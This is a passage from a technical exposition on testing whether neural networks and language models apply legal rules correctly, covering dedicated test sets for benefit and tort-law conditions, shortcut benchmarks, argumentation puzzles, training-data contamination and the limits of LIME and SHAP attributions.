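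A tester can check the developer's claim by finding cases where the supposed reason appears without the things that usually accompany it, then getting the correct answer independently of the model. In medicine, the patient's later diagnosis can provide that answer. The markers on the chest X-rays fail this check because swapping them changed the model's output, even though it could not have changed who was ill. A real sign of disease would still predict the diagnosis at a hospital with different markers.

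In law, a pattern that keeps predicting correctly may still not be a reason. Suppose applicants from one region win more often because judges are prejudiced in their favour. A model that uses the region will predict verdicts well on new cases, but no judge could cite the region to justify a decision. A newly found pattern counts as a legal reason only if somebody states it as a rule and courts are willing to apply it openly to other people, as the Dutch court did with proper social conduct. Until a developer can offer such a rule, it makes sense to treat the disagreement as a fault in the model, since shortcuts are common and a developer can claim a hidden reason for any of them.

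## Building test cases that isolate one part of the rule

Once the reference rule is written down, a tester can invent applicants for whom only one condition is in doubt. If the model gets such an applicant wrong, the tester knows which condition it mishandled.

Steging and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary held-out cases, and continue only if it is high enough for the intended use.
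2. Choose the conditions to check, and build a *dedicated test set* for each one. In these cases every other condition holds, so the answer depends on the chosen condition alone.
3. Run the model on each set and compare its outputs with the reference rule, looking at individual outputs as well as the score.

They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program on inputs with known correct outputs. The comparison is not exact, because a programmer can run a single function by itself, while a network has no separate part that handles age. The tester therefore has to submit a complete application each time and make sure that nothing else in it could cause a refusal. But the tester needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the procedure works for any kind of model.

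### A test of the age condition, by hand

Suppose an applicant has paid all five contributions, lives in the UK, has £1,800 in savings and is married to an in-patient 30 miles away, so five of the six conditions hold. The tester changes only the applicant's age and sex, and works out the correct answers from C₁.

| Age | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | no | no |
| 59 | no | no |
| 60 | yes | no |
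| 64 | yes | no |
| 65 | yes | yes |
| 80 | yes | yes |

A network that ignores age and pays everybody gets 6 of these 12 cases right. One that starts paying women at 45 and men at 50 gets 8 right. One that uses 60 for both sexes gets 10, and so does one that uses 65. Because the last two networks have the same score, only their individual answers show that the first pays men who are too young and the second refuses women who qualify.

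The test set includes ages just below and at each threshold to catch small mistakes, and 30-year-olds to catch large ones. Without the 30-year-olds, the network that pays from 45 and 50 would make the same mistakes as the network that pays everybody.

Twelve cases that share one set of background facts are still too few, because a network might respond to age only when the applicant has little money. The other facts should vary too, within ranges that satisfy their conditions. Steging and colleagues increase age in steps of five years and repeat each combination of age and sex 1,000 times with different background facts, which makes 40,000 applicants. Of these, 57.5 per cent are too young. A second set of 40,000 tests the distance condition in the same way, and exactly half of its applicants qualify.

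### Networks trained on type A data

The replication used three kinds of network and repeated every experiment 50 times with new data. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer, trained on type A data.

| Test set | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Trained on 2,400 cases | Trained on 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases (type A) | 50% | 50% | 98.97% | 99.80% |
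| Age and sex | 42.5% | 57.5% | 52.14% | 60.22% |
| Patient type and distance | 50% | 50% | 50.05% | 64.44% |

With 2,400 training cases, the networks learned almost nothing about distance. Their scores on that test had a standard deviation of only 0.09 percentage points over the 50 repetitions. This suggests that nearly every network gave nearly every applicant the same answer, which in 1993 was "yes".

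The age score of 52.14 per cent also looks like guessing, but it is about ten points above the score for always paying and five points below the score for always refusing. A network that refused only the five-year-olds and ten-year-olds, and paid everyone else, would score 52.5 per cent. The individual networks differed more here, with a standard deviation of four points, so some had learned more of the condition than others.

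Training the networks on twenty times as much data helped only a little. They scored 60.22 per cent on the age test and 64.44 per cent on the distance test. If they approved everyone who qualified, they still wrongly approved about 69 per cent of the applicants who were too young and about 71 per cent of those at the wrong distance. Networks with more layers did slightly better, reaching at most 65 per cent on age and 66.5 per cent on distance.

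Steging and colleagues also plotted the average output of the three-layer networks against the applicant's age, with one curve for women and one for men. With 2,400 type A cases, the curves were nowhere near the ideal step from 0 to 1 at pensionable age, and with 50,000 they were still well short of it. Such a plot shows where a network goes wrong, which a score can't do, but averaging over 50 networks hides how each one behaves. A curve that climbs slowly from 40 to 70 could come from networks that each respond gradually to age, or from networks that each have a sharp threshold at a different age. Anyone checking a network before it goes into use should plot that network's output on its own.

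### The same conditions in a simpler setting

To test whether these networks can represent a condition in which the meaning of one fact depends on another, Steging and colleagues reduced the rule for the benefit to the two conditions on age and distance, and removed the 52 irrelevant facts. With 50,000 type A cases, networks with two hidden layers now scored 99.88 per cent on the age test and 98.14 per cent on the distance test. Their output curves were very close to the ideal steps.

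Networks of this kind can therefore learn both conditions, and they probably did so here mainly because ignoring either one would have caused many more errors in training. With only two conditions, a refused applicant fails at most one other condition that could lead the network to the right answer. A network that ignored one condition would be wrong on roughly one ordinary case in ten, instead of one in a hundred or fewer, and training would keep correcting it. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation by itself, because it removed the irrelevant facts at the same time as the four conditions. But Bench-Capon had found that those facts made little difference, and training on the full benefit with differently chosen cases gives a similar result.

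### Why 91 per cent can be a poor score

A dedicated test set has its own base rate, which can make a bad result look good. The clearest example is Dutch tort law, which Steging and colleagues tested next. They built one set for unlawfulness (c₃ in the earlier formula) and one for imputability (c₂), which means whether the person is answerable for the act.

Networks trained on 5,000 examples, enough to include practically all of the 1,024 possible cases, scored 100 per cent or close to it on every test. A lookup table could do the same, so this result is not very informative. The researchers therefore also trained networks on 500 examples, which covered about a third of the possible cases. These networks still scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary test cases, but 91 to 94 per cent on the imputability test.

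Fault, law or common opinion alone is enough to make a person answerable, so the condition fails in only one of the eight combinations of these facts, the one where all three are absent. A model that always answers "yes" will therefore be right in 87.5 per cent of the test cases.

The more useful figure is the share of "no" cases that the network gets wrong. If a is the network's accuracy, b is the accuracy of always answering "yes", and all the errors are on "no" cases, then

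share of "no" cases wrong = (1 − a)/(1 − b)

For an accuracy of 91.22 per cent, this is 8.78/12.5, or about 70 per cent.

| | Unlawfulness test | Imputability test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 168 | 128 |
| Cases where the answer is "no" | 56 | 16 |
| Accuracy of always answering "yes" | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy of the networks | 92.8–95.7% | 91.2–94.4% |
| "No" cases that the networks get wrong | 13–22% | 45–70% |

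The networks were almost equally accurate on the two tests, but they had learned most of what makes an act unlawful and much less about who is responsible for it.

The make-up of the training data may explain this. The 500 examples covered 362 of the 1,024 possible cases (35.35 per cent), which matches including all 112 cases with a duty to pay and 250 of the 912 without one. On average, only about four of those 250 would fail on imputability alone, compared with about 15 on unlawfulness alone. About 12 of the 16 "no" cases in the imputability test would therefore have been new to the networks. If the networks were right about the cases they had trained on, they got between 7 and 11 of the new ones wrong.

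Steging and colleagues judge the networks more harshly, saying they "largely ignored" imputability. They base this on the three-layer networks' average output on the "no" cases, given as 0.875 for imputability and 0.018 for unlawfulness. These averages don't fit the accuracies in the same paper. An average output of 0.018 would mean an accuracy of nearly 99 per cent or above on the unlawfulness test, but the three-layer networks scored 92.96 per cent. An average of 0.875 would mean an accuracy below 91 per cent on the imputability test, but they scored 91.45. The accuracies are safer to rely on, because the paper reports them for all three kinds of network, with their spread over the 50 repetitions.

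### From forms to sentences

In the legal experiments, every case is a row of numbers, but a language model reads text. The tester therefore has to express the chosen condition in words and make sure the rest of the wording doesn't reveal the answer.

Researchers first built such test cases on a large scale for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using shortcuts, such as answering "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". But it usually works on the models' training data, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 sentence pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it.

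The HANS test is built from sentence templates for three such shortcuts. For each shortcut, it has 5,000 pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one. The four models tested, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, were nearly always right on the first kind of pair. They mostly scored below 10 per cent on the second kind, where guessing would score 50.

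BERT's accuracy also varied between templates that tested the same shortcut. It was right 39 per cent of the time when the first sentence joined two people with "and", but never when the second sentence swapped subject and object. A tester who had used only one template would have misjudged the extent of the fault. Accuracy also varies between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), copies of BERT that scored similarly on ordinary tests ranged from 5 to 55 per cent on the pairs where word overlap misleads.

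Two related methods, contrast sets and CheckList, followed in 2020. People who know a benchmark well make a contrast set by editing its test items slightly, usually just enough to change the correct answer. CheckList is a scheme for planning tests by ability, and it includes tests in which an edit should leave the model's answer unchanged and others in which it should move the answer in a known direction, much like the partial tests for credit decisions described earlier.

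### Puzzles about lying witnesses

HANS is a fixed, published list of sentences, so developers can end up training on it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) instead wrote a program that generates new puzzles on demand (*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*). The prompt states the rule: believe a witness unless there is testimony that the witness is lying. The model only has to apply this rule, not learn it from examples.

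Every puzzle starts as an *attack graph*, a pair (𝒜, ℰ) in which 𝒜 is a set of arguments and ℰ is a set of arrows between them. An arrow A ← B means argument B attacks argument A. Each argument is one witness's testimony, and an attack is a claim that another witness is lying. The program then turns the graph into English, choosing from 474 names and 90 everyday statements.

In the simplest puzzles, the witnesses form a chain. Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, Charlie says that Bob is lying, and so on. Nobody contradicts the last witness, so we believe them and reject the witness before them. That means we believe the one before that, and the verdicts alternate back to Alice. We should therefore believe Alice exactly when the number of witnesses is odd.

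In the branching puzzles, several chains attack Alice at once. If the chains have lengths m₁, …, mₖ, then

believe Alice ⟺ every mᵢ is even

Suppose Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's statement gives us reason not to believe Charlie, but nobody has contradicted Bob, so we shouldn't believe Alice. One chain of odd length is enough to reject her. As a result, the correct answer is "yes" in only 8.85 per cent of the branching puzzles, so always answering "no" scores 91.15 per cent.

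Steging and colleagues tested six widely used models from late 2024 on chains of 1 to 25 witnesses and on every branching graph with up to 15 witnesses.

| | Chains | Branching | Branching, sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed answer | 52.0% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4% | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 51.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6% | 46.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% | 58.5% | 79.1% |
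| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8% | 33.6% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 86.8% | 89.7% |

On chains, most models did better with an odd number of witnesses than with an even one, because they answered "yes" too often. GPT-4o almost always solved puzzles with two witnesses, but did badly on even chains of four or more. In the answers the researchers read, the explanation for a wrong "yes" was often that nobody had backed up the accusation of lying, though the rule in the prompt doesn't require any backing.

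On the branching puzzles, every model scored lower than it would have by always answering "no", which is nearly always correct. Shuffling the sentences raised every model's accuracy, even though it should make the puzzles harder. This is partly because the models tended to accept the first witness's account, and after shuffling the first witness was usually no longer Alice, so they answered "yes" less often.

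Accuracy can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose by three points after shuffling, but the share of "yes" puzzles it solved fell from 79 to 35 per cent. Steging and colleagues therefore prefer Matthews' correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for always choosing the more common answer. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, Sonnet's score fell from 49 to 32, while GPT-4o's rose from 24 to 32.

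o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved all 75 of the chains it was given, sometimes by using the odd–even pattern. Counting witnesses gives the right answer on chains but would solve only about half of the branching puzzles, so a test made up of chains can't show whether a model is following the attacks or counting. On 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, o1-preview scored 91.6 per cent. In all 22 of its errors, it answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no".

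### What newer models do

Because a program makes the puzzles, a tester can make them harder as models improve. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini solved every puzzle in an older set about who is lying, but 28.8 per cent of a harder set in which it is impossible to tell whether some people are lying.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses problems much more complex than a chain of accusations. Its arguments are built from premises and rules of different strengths, and a stronger argument can withstand an attack from a weaker one. There are 1,440 problems of twelve kinds. In some, the model must say which claims survive, and in others it must add or change something so that a given claim wins. A separate program calculates or checks the answers. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 34.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5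 Pro. It scored 88.1 per cent on the five simplest of the fifteen levels and 76.5 per cent on the five most complex. Deveci and colleagues tested no Claude models and none of OpenAI's closed models, so today's best model may well score higher.

Dividing the problems by kind matters as much for these models as it did for the benefit networks. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 57.5 per cent of the problems in which it had to find where the support for a rejected claim breaks down and which attacks are responsible. Models did even worse on problems in which they had to rank reasons so that certain claims win, and the only solution was to rank one premise above another. No model solved more than 26.7 per cent of these at any setting, and in 31 of the 42 combinations of model and setting, the model solved at most 2 out of 60. The models seem to be missing part of the rule, which the overall score would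 not have shown.

### When the model has already seen the test

*Contamination* means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A contaminated model can give the right answer from memory, so its score no longer shows whether it can apply the rule. The networks in the legal experiments were not contaminated, because the researchers controlled all their training data. But language models train on much of the public internet, and outsiders rarely know what their training data included.

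*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) showed the effect with 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions that had different solutions. Eleven leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently giving the original solution. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), even models that reason at length gave the original solution to an altered puzzle about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the researchers moved the altered puzzle into a different setting but kept its logic the same, so the familiar wording had misled them.

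The most careful study of this in law is *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used SARA, a public collection of tax cases from 2020. Each task is either to judge whether a statement about a case is true or to calculate how much tax a person owes. SARA's tax rules also exist as a computer program, so the researchers could change the numbers in a case or in the law and calculate the new correct answer.

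They first measured how well each model recognised the collection. In a multiple-choice quiz, the model had to pick the original text of a case from among reworded versions. Models favour some answer positions over others, so the researchers put the original in positions that the model seldom chose, and corrected for chance with

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the model picked the original and pₑ is how often it picked that position when the original was not there. A κ of 0 means no recognition and 1 means complete recognition. The lowest estimates were 0.905 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.245 for GPT-4o. Models that recognised more of the cases also tended to answer more questions correctly. That alone proves little, since the newer models are also more capable, as the researchers acknowledge.

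Changing the numbers is a better test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included the law and the model answered directly.

| | Original | New numbers in the case | New numbers in the law | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, true or false | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, true or false | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1, true or false | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-5, exact tax | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
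| Gemini 3 Pro, exact tax | 81 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1, exact tax | 42 | 38 | 49 | 32 |

Gemini 3 Pro's 24-point drop on the true-or-false questions fits the idea that it remembered the originals. So does the steady score of GPT-4.1, which recognised far fewer cases in the quiz. But the new questions may also be harder. In the cases with new numbers, a false statement gives a tax only 1 to 5 per cent away from the correct amount, so a small arithmetic slip is enough to get the answer wrong. The exact-tax questions don't have this problem. GPT-5 lost only six points on them and Gemini 3 Pro eight, which is probably a better estimate of how much memory helped.

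The results for GPT-4.1 are another reason for caution. When both sets of numbers had changed, it judged 84 per cent of the statements correctly but calculated the exact tax in only 32 per cent of the matching exact-tax cases. The two types of case involve different people and sums, but the gap suggests that a model can get the true-or-false questions right without working out the tax.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also had the models translate each case into logic and left the calculation to the program that contains the tax rules. GPT-5 then scored 95 per cent on all four versions of the true-or-false questions. Because the program applies the rule, remembering old answers does little to help the model. But on questions that involve concepts and no arithmetic, such as who counts as a dependant, GPT-5 scored 81 per cent this way and 90 per cent when it answered directly.

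Rewording a question is a weak check for memorisation, since GPT-5 did equally well on reworded questions of that conceptual kind. The change has to alter the correct answer. It also helps to keep the new cases as hard as the old ones, because otherwise a lower score could mean either that the model had memorised the originals or that the test got harder.

### What dedicated tests miss

A model can pass a dedicated test and still behave wrongly between the tested points. Steging and colleagues' age test contains only multiples of five, so a network that paid women from 56 and men from 61 would score 100 per cent while wrongly paying everyone in the last four years before pensionable age. Testing each side of every threshold solves this for numbers. Text is harder to test because a sentence has no next value to check. In the witness puzzles, models often gave different answers when the names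 and statements changed but the graph stayed the same. Steging and colleagues didn't check how much the answers varied across repeats of the same prompt, so they couldn't tell whether the wording caused the differences.

Dedicated tests also miss combinations of failures, because they break one condition at a time and real applicants can fail several. Of the 1,024 possible cases in the tort-law domain, 574 fail at least two conditions, and none of these would appear in a dedicated test even if the tester built a set for each of the five conditions. A network could refuse correctly whenever a single condition failed and still go wrong when two failed together. Ordinary test cases include such combinations, so the accuracy check in the first step is still needed.

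The most serious limit is that testers find only what they thought to look for. Steging and colleagues built sets for two of the six benefit conditions, the same two that Bench-Capon had examined. The networks' poor scores on type B data imply that they also applied some of the other four badly, but identifying which ones would require a dedicated set for each. Shortcuts outside the rule are even harder to find. No medical rule mentions the lettering on an X-ray, for example, so a tester working through the rule condition by condition would have no reason to vary it. To suspect the lettering, the tester needs some way to see which parts of the input the model responds to.

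## What feature attributions reveal and what they miss

A *feature attribution* is a score for how much an input contributed to a model's output. Testers can calculate these scores without a reference rule, so the scores can alert them to something the rule doesn't cover, such as the lettering on an X-ray. It is less clear whether the scores can also show that a model applies the rule correctly.

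### Turning the network around

Bench-Capon tried an early form of attribution in 1993. He reversed the benefit network, making the decision the input and the 64 facts the outputs, and retrained it on the cases. Given the decision "entitled", the reversed network produced a number between 0 and 1 for each fact. An irrelevant fact should get about 0.5, so he ranked the facts by how far their numbers were from 0.5.

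Marriage ranked first, with a score of 0.995, and absence from the UK ranked second, with 0.016. The five contributions, capital and age followed, then two irrelevant facts, and then sex. Distance (0.56) and patient type (0.409) were not in the top twelve.

These numbers look like the average value of each fact among applicants who qualify. For example, each contribution appears in five of the six combinations that meet the contributions condition. If the combinations are equally common, each contribution averages 5/6, or 0.83, close to the 0.84 average of the reversed network's five numbers. The list therefore probably describes the applicants more than it describes the original network. Age ranks high on the list, although two of the three original networks ignored age.

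Averages also explain why distance and patient type disappeared. Their condition is an *exclusive or*, which holds when exactly one of the statements "the patient is an in-patient" and "the hospital is at least 50 miles away" is true. About half of the successful applicants are visiting a nearby in-patient and half a distant out-patient, so both features average near the middle of their ranges. We can tell whether the condition holds only by looking at both features together.

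### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains one decision at a time and needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
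4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the model's outputs on the copies.

If f(z) is the model's output on copy z, g(z) is the simple formula's output and π(z) is the copy's weight, the fitting step makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The numbers by which g multiplies the inputs are the explanation.

Suppose a model applies the distance condition correctly, and the applicant is visiting an in-patient nearby. Patient type and distance can each stay the same or switch, which gives four possible copies. The model approves payment for the unchanged copy and the one in which both facts have switched. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting sum gives both facts a score of zero, just as the reversed network effectively did. If each switch halves a copy's weight, both facts score 1/3. The explanation therefore depends on how quickly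 the user chooses to make the weights fall.

### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes its scores from game theory. A *Shapley value* is a player's fair share of what a team earns, based on how much the player adds to every possible smaller team. In the paper's method, SHAP, the players are the facts of a case and the earnings are the model's output.

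Let v(S) be the model's average output when the facts in set S keep the applicant's values and the other facts vary. With n facts in total, the score of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out fact i, and |S| is the number of facts in S. This amounts to fixing the facts one at a time, recording how much the average output changes when fact i's turn comes, and averaging over all possible orders.

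Two facts have only two possible orders, so we can do the calculation by hand. For the same applicant, we assume that in-patients and out-patients are equally common, and that near and distant hospitals are too. The table compares the correct rule with a faulty network that pays for visits to nearby in-patients but never for visits to out-patients.

| | Correct rule | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|
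| Average output, nothing fixed | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Patient type fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Distance fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both fixed | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score for patient type | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| SHAP score for distance | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Under the correct rule, fixing either fact first changes nothing, and then fixing the other adds 1/2. Each fact goes first in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/4, the average of 0 and 1/2. SHAP therefore detects the pair of facts that the reversed network missed. In the faulty network, fixing either fact first adds 1/4, and then fixing the other adds 1/2, so both facts score 3/8, which is higher than under the correct rule.

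People often summarise SHAP scores by averaging their absolute values over many cases. If we do this for all four kinds of applicant, both facts average exactly 1/4 under both the correct rule and the faulty network. The two summary charts would be identical, although the faulty network wrongly refuses a quarter of all applicants.

SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet two further requirements. A missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes in a way that never reduces what the input adds. An exact calculation for the 64 facts of the benefit would involve about 18 billion billion sets of facts, so software estimates the scores from a sample.

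### Using a fact and using it correctly

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied LIME and SHAP to the benefit networks, whose faults they already knew from dedicated tests. They averaged the SHAP scores over 500 type A cases and charted the 20 facts with the highest averages. They also examined 120 LIME explanations, which did not contradict the SHAP results.

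In the chart for the networks trained on 2,400 type A cases, most of the twelve relevant facts had high scores, but sex and patient type were missing, and distance scored about the same as the irrelevant facts. The absence of patient type correctly pointed to a fault, since these networks were only guessing on the distance test. The absence of sex means less, because sex matters for so few applicants. Age was not missing, even though the networks had learned little of the age condition.

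After the networks were trained on 50,000 type A cases, patient type and distance had high attribution scores, and the irrelevant facts had lower scores than before. The chart now looked right, but the networks still got only 64 per cent on the distance test. They had started to use both facts without learning how the two combine. Steging and colleagues conclude that a system can identify which facts are important without learning why they are important.

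The scores for a single case can differ from the average. One applicant was a woman of 84 who had paid every contribution except the first and whose spouse was an out-patient at a hospital 74 miles away. The network trained on 50,000 type A cases correctly granted her the benefit, but LIME and SHAP gave low scores to her sex, the patient type and the distance. Only someone who knows the rule can tell which of these low scores are right. The low score for sex is right, because she is past the age limits for both men and women. The other two are suspicious, because she would lose the benefit if the hospital were 40 miles away.

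SHAP was still useful because it separated most of the 12 relevant facts from the 52 irrelevant ones without using the reference rule. But a single score per fact can't show where a threshold lies or how two facts combine, and the networks had made their mistakes on these two points.

### When attributions disagree

Different attribution methods often give very different scores for the same decision, according to earlier work reviewed in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). One reason is that the methods measure different things. A *gradient*, for example, measures how much the output would change after a tiny change in one input. For the 84-year-old, a sound network would have a gradient of almost zero for age, because being a year older or younger would make no difference. Her SHAP score for age would be positive,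 because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, who may well be too young. Both scores are correct, but the positive SHAP score does not mean that getting older would help her claim.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of mistake is hard to avoid. Their theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some comparison cases. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients along a path from a comparison case to the real one.

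A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the output depends only on age, and ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The SHAP score for age is then the output minus the average output. Consider an applicant of 50 and three models:

- f(age) = 0.5
- f(age) = age/100
- f(age) = 1 − age/100

All three models give this applicant a score of 0.5, which is also each model's average output, so age gets an attribution of zero in each. Yet one model ignores age, another favours older people, and the third favours younger people.

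The theorem extends this to any score and any behaviour near a given case. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it further away until the average produces the desired score. Suppose someone tries to work out from the scores alone which of two behaviours a model has. Call the worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of recognising the other the specificity. Then

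sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that the input can take more than a few values and that the models are flexible enough, as most neural networks are. It therefore applies to distance but not to a yes-or-no fact such as marriage.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to an input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the three image datasets.

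The mistake also has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The safer way to test whether an input matters is to change it and run the model again. A handful of runs would be enough for a single fact. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

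Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how much an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced it. They call an explanation informative only if the set of remaining models is less able to fit arbitrary data than the original set. Decision trees are flow charts of simple questions. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for those with few levels. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, and it is uninformative unless the model's output is known to change gradually as its input changes. The researchers doubt that current methods of this kind satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act.

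Their standard may be too strict for the person who receives a decision. A woman who learns that she would have qualified with £500 less in savings can check and dispute that claim, even if she learns nothing about other applicants. The standard is reasonable for someone judging the whole model, because an explanation of one decision is weak evidence of how the model makes others.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

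Attributions have revealed shortcuts in models that scored well on held-out data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether online posts came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group.

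This shortcut was easy to find because it was common and any reader could see that the word was irrelevant. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested shortcuts that were harder to detect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on the added feature.

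When the researchers knew what to look for, attributions usually highlighted the tag or the stripes, but were less reliable for the blur. Attributions also highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared each attribution with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Models that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the attribution method, while models that did not rely on it scored between 0.73 and 0.81.

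The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. Some saw attributions from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Others saw the most influential training examples, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a concept the user chooses affects the output. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

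| | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who were not warned about possible shortcuts rated the shortcut model 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without an explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Those shown training examples were equally cautious about the normal model, so the caution did not help them choose between the two. Only people who were warned and saw TCAV results rejected the shortcut model.

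*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure of how well different types of explanation do this. But even if the explanations contained this information, Adebayo and colleagues' participants mostly failed to act on it. Their results also suggest why LIME succeeded with the discussion groups. An attribution can highlight a visible shortcut only in a case that contains it, and someone still has to recognise the shortcut as irrelevant.

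### Passages of text as explanations

Scores for thousands of words are hard to read, so some methods pick out short passages instead. Researchers call these passages "rationales", although they contain only evidence the model may have used and do not state a rule.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compares two such methods on a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. MaRC learns which parts of the text it can hide without changing the prediction. ISR applies several attribution methods to each case and keeps the passages that affect the output most.

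The researchers measured *sufficiency*, which is how much of its confidence the model keeps when it sees only the passages, and *comprehensiveness*, which is how much confidence it loses when the passages are removed. They adjusted both measures for how the model behaves on a blank text.

| | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 |

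MaRC looks clearly better here, but when the researchers removed the highlighted words and retrained the model, ISR did better than MaRC, and neither was the best method overall.

A legal expert then read only the passages that ISR and MaRC had selected from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. The expert judged whether the passages supported that finding and whether they were enough to reach it. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Another expert chose fewer and longer passages from the same cases, 91 compared with MaRC's 168. Three older open language models were poor substitutes for the expert judge. Their best agreement with the expert was a κ of 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

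These results don't show whether the model or the extraction is at fault. The model may rely on meaningless fragments, in which case its rationale is unsound, or it may use whole sentences that the methods cut up badly. The settings encouraged short passages, since ISR could take as few as five words or parts of words and no more than 2.5 per cent of a document at a time. To tell which is happening, a tester would have to edit the facts in the document. For instance, if a passage mentions a six-year delay, the tester can change it to six weeks throughout and see whether the prediction changes.

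### Attributions first, tests afterwards

Attributions are most useful at the start, when the tester doesn't yet know what might be wrong. A workable procedure is:

1. Calculate attributions for a varied set of cases, including some that the model got wrong and some from every source of data. Ten random cases have a 92 per cent chance of including a shortcut that appears in 22 per cent of cases, but only a 10 per cent chance of including one that appears in 1 per cent.
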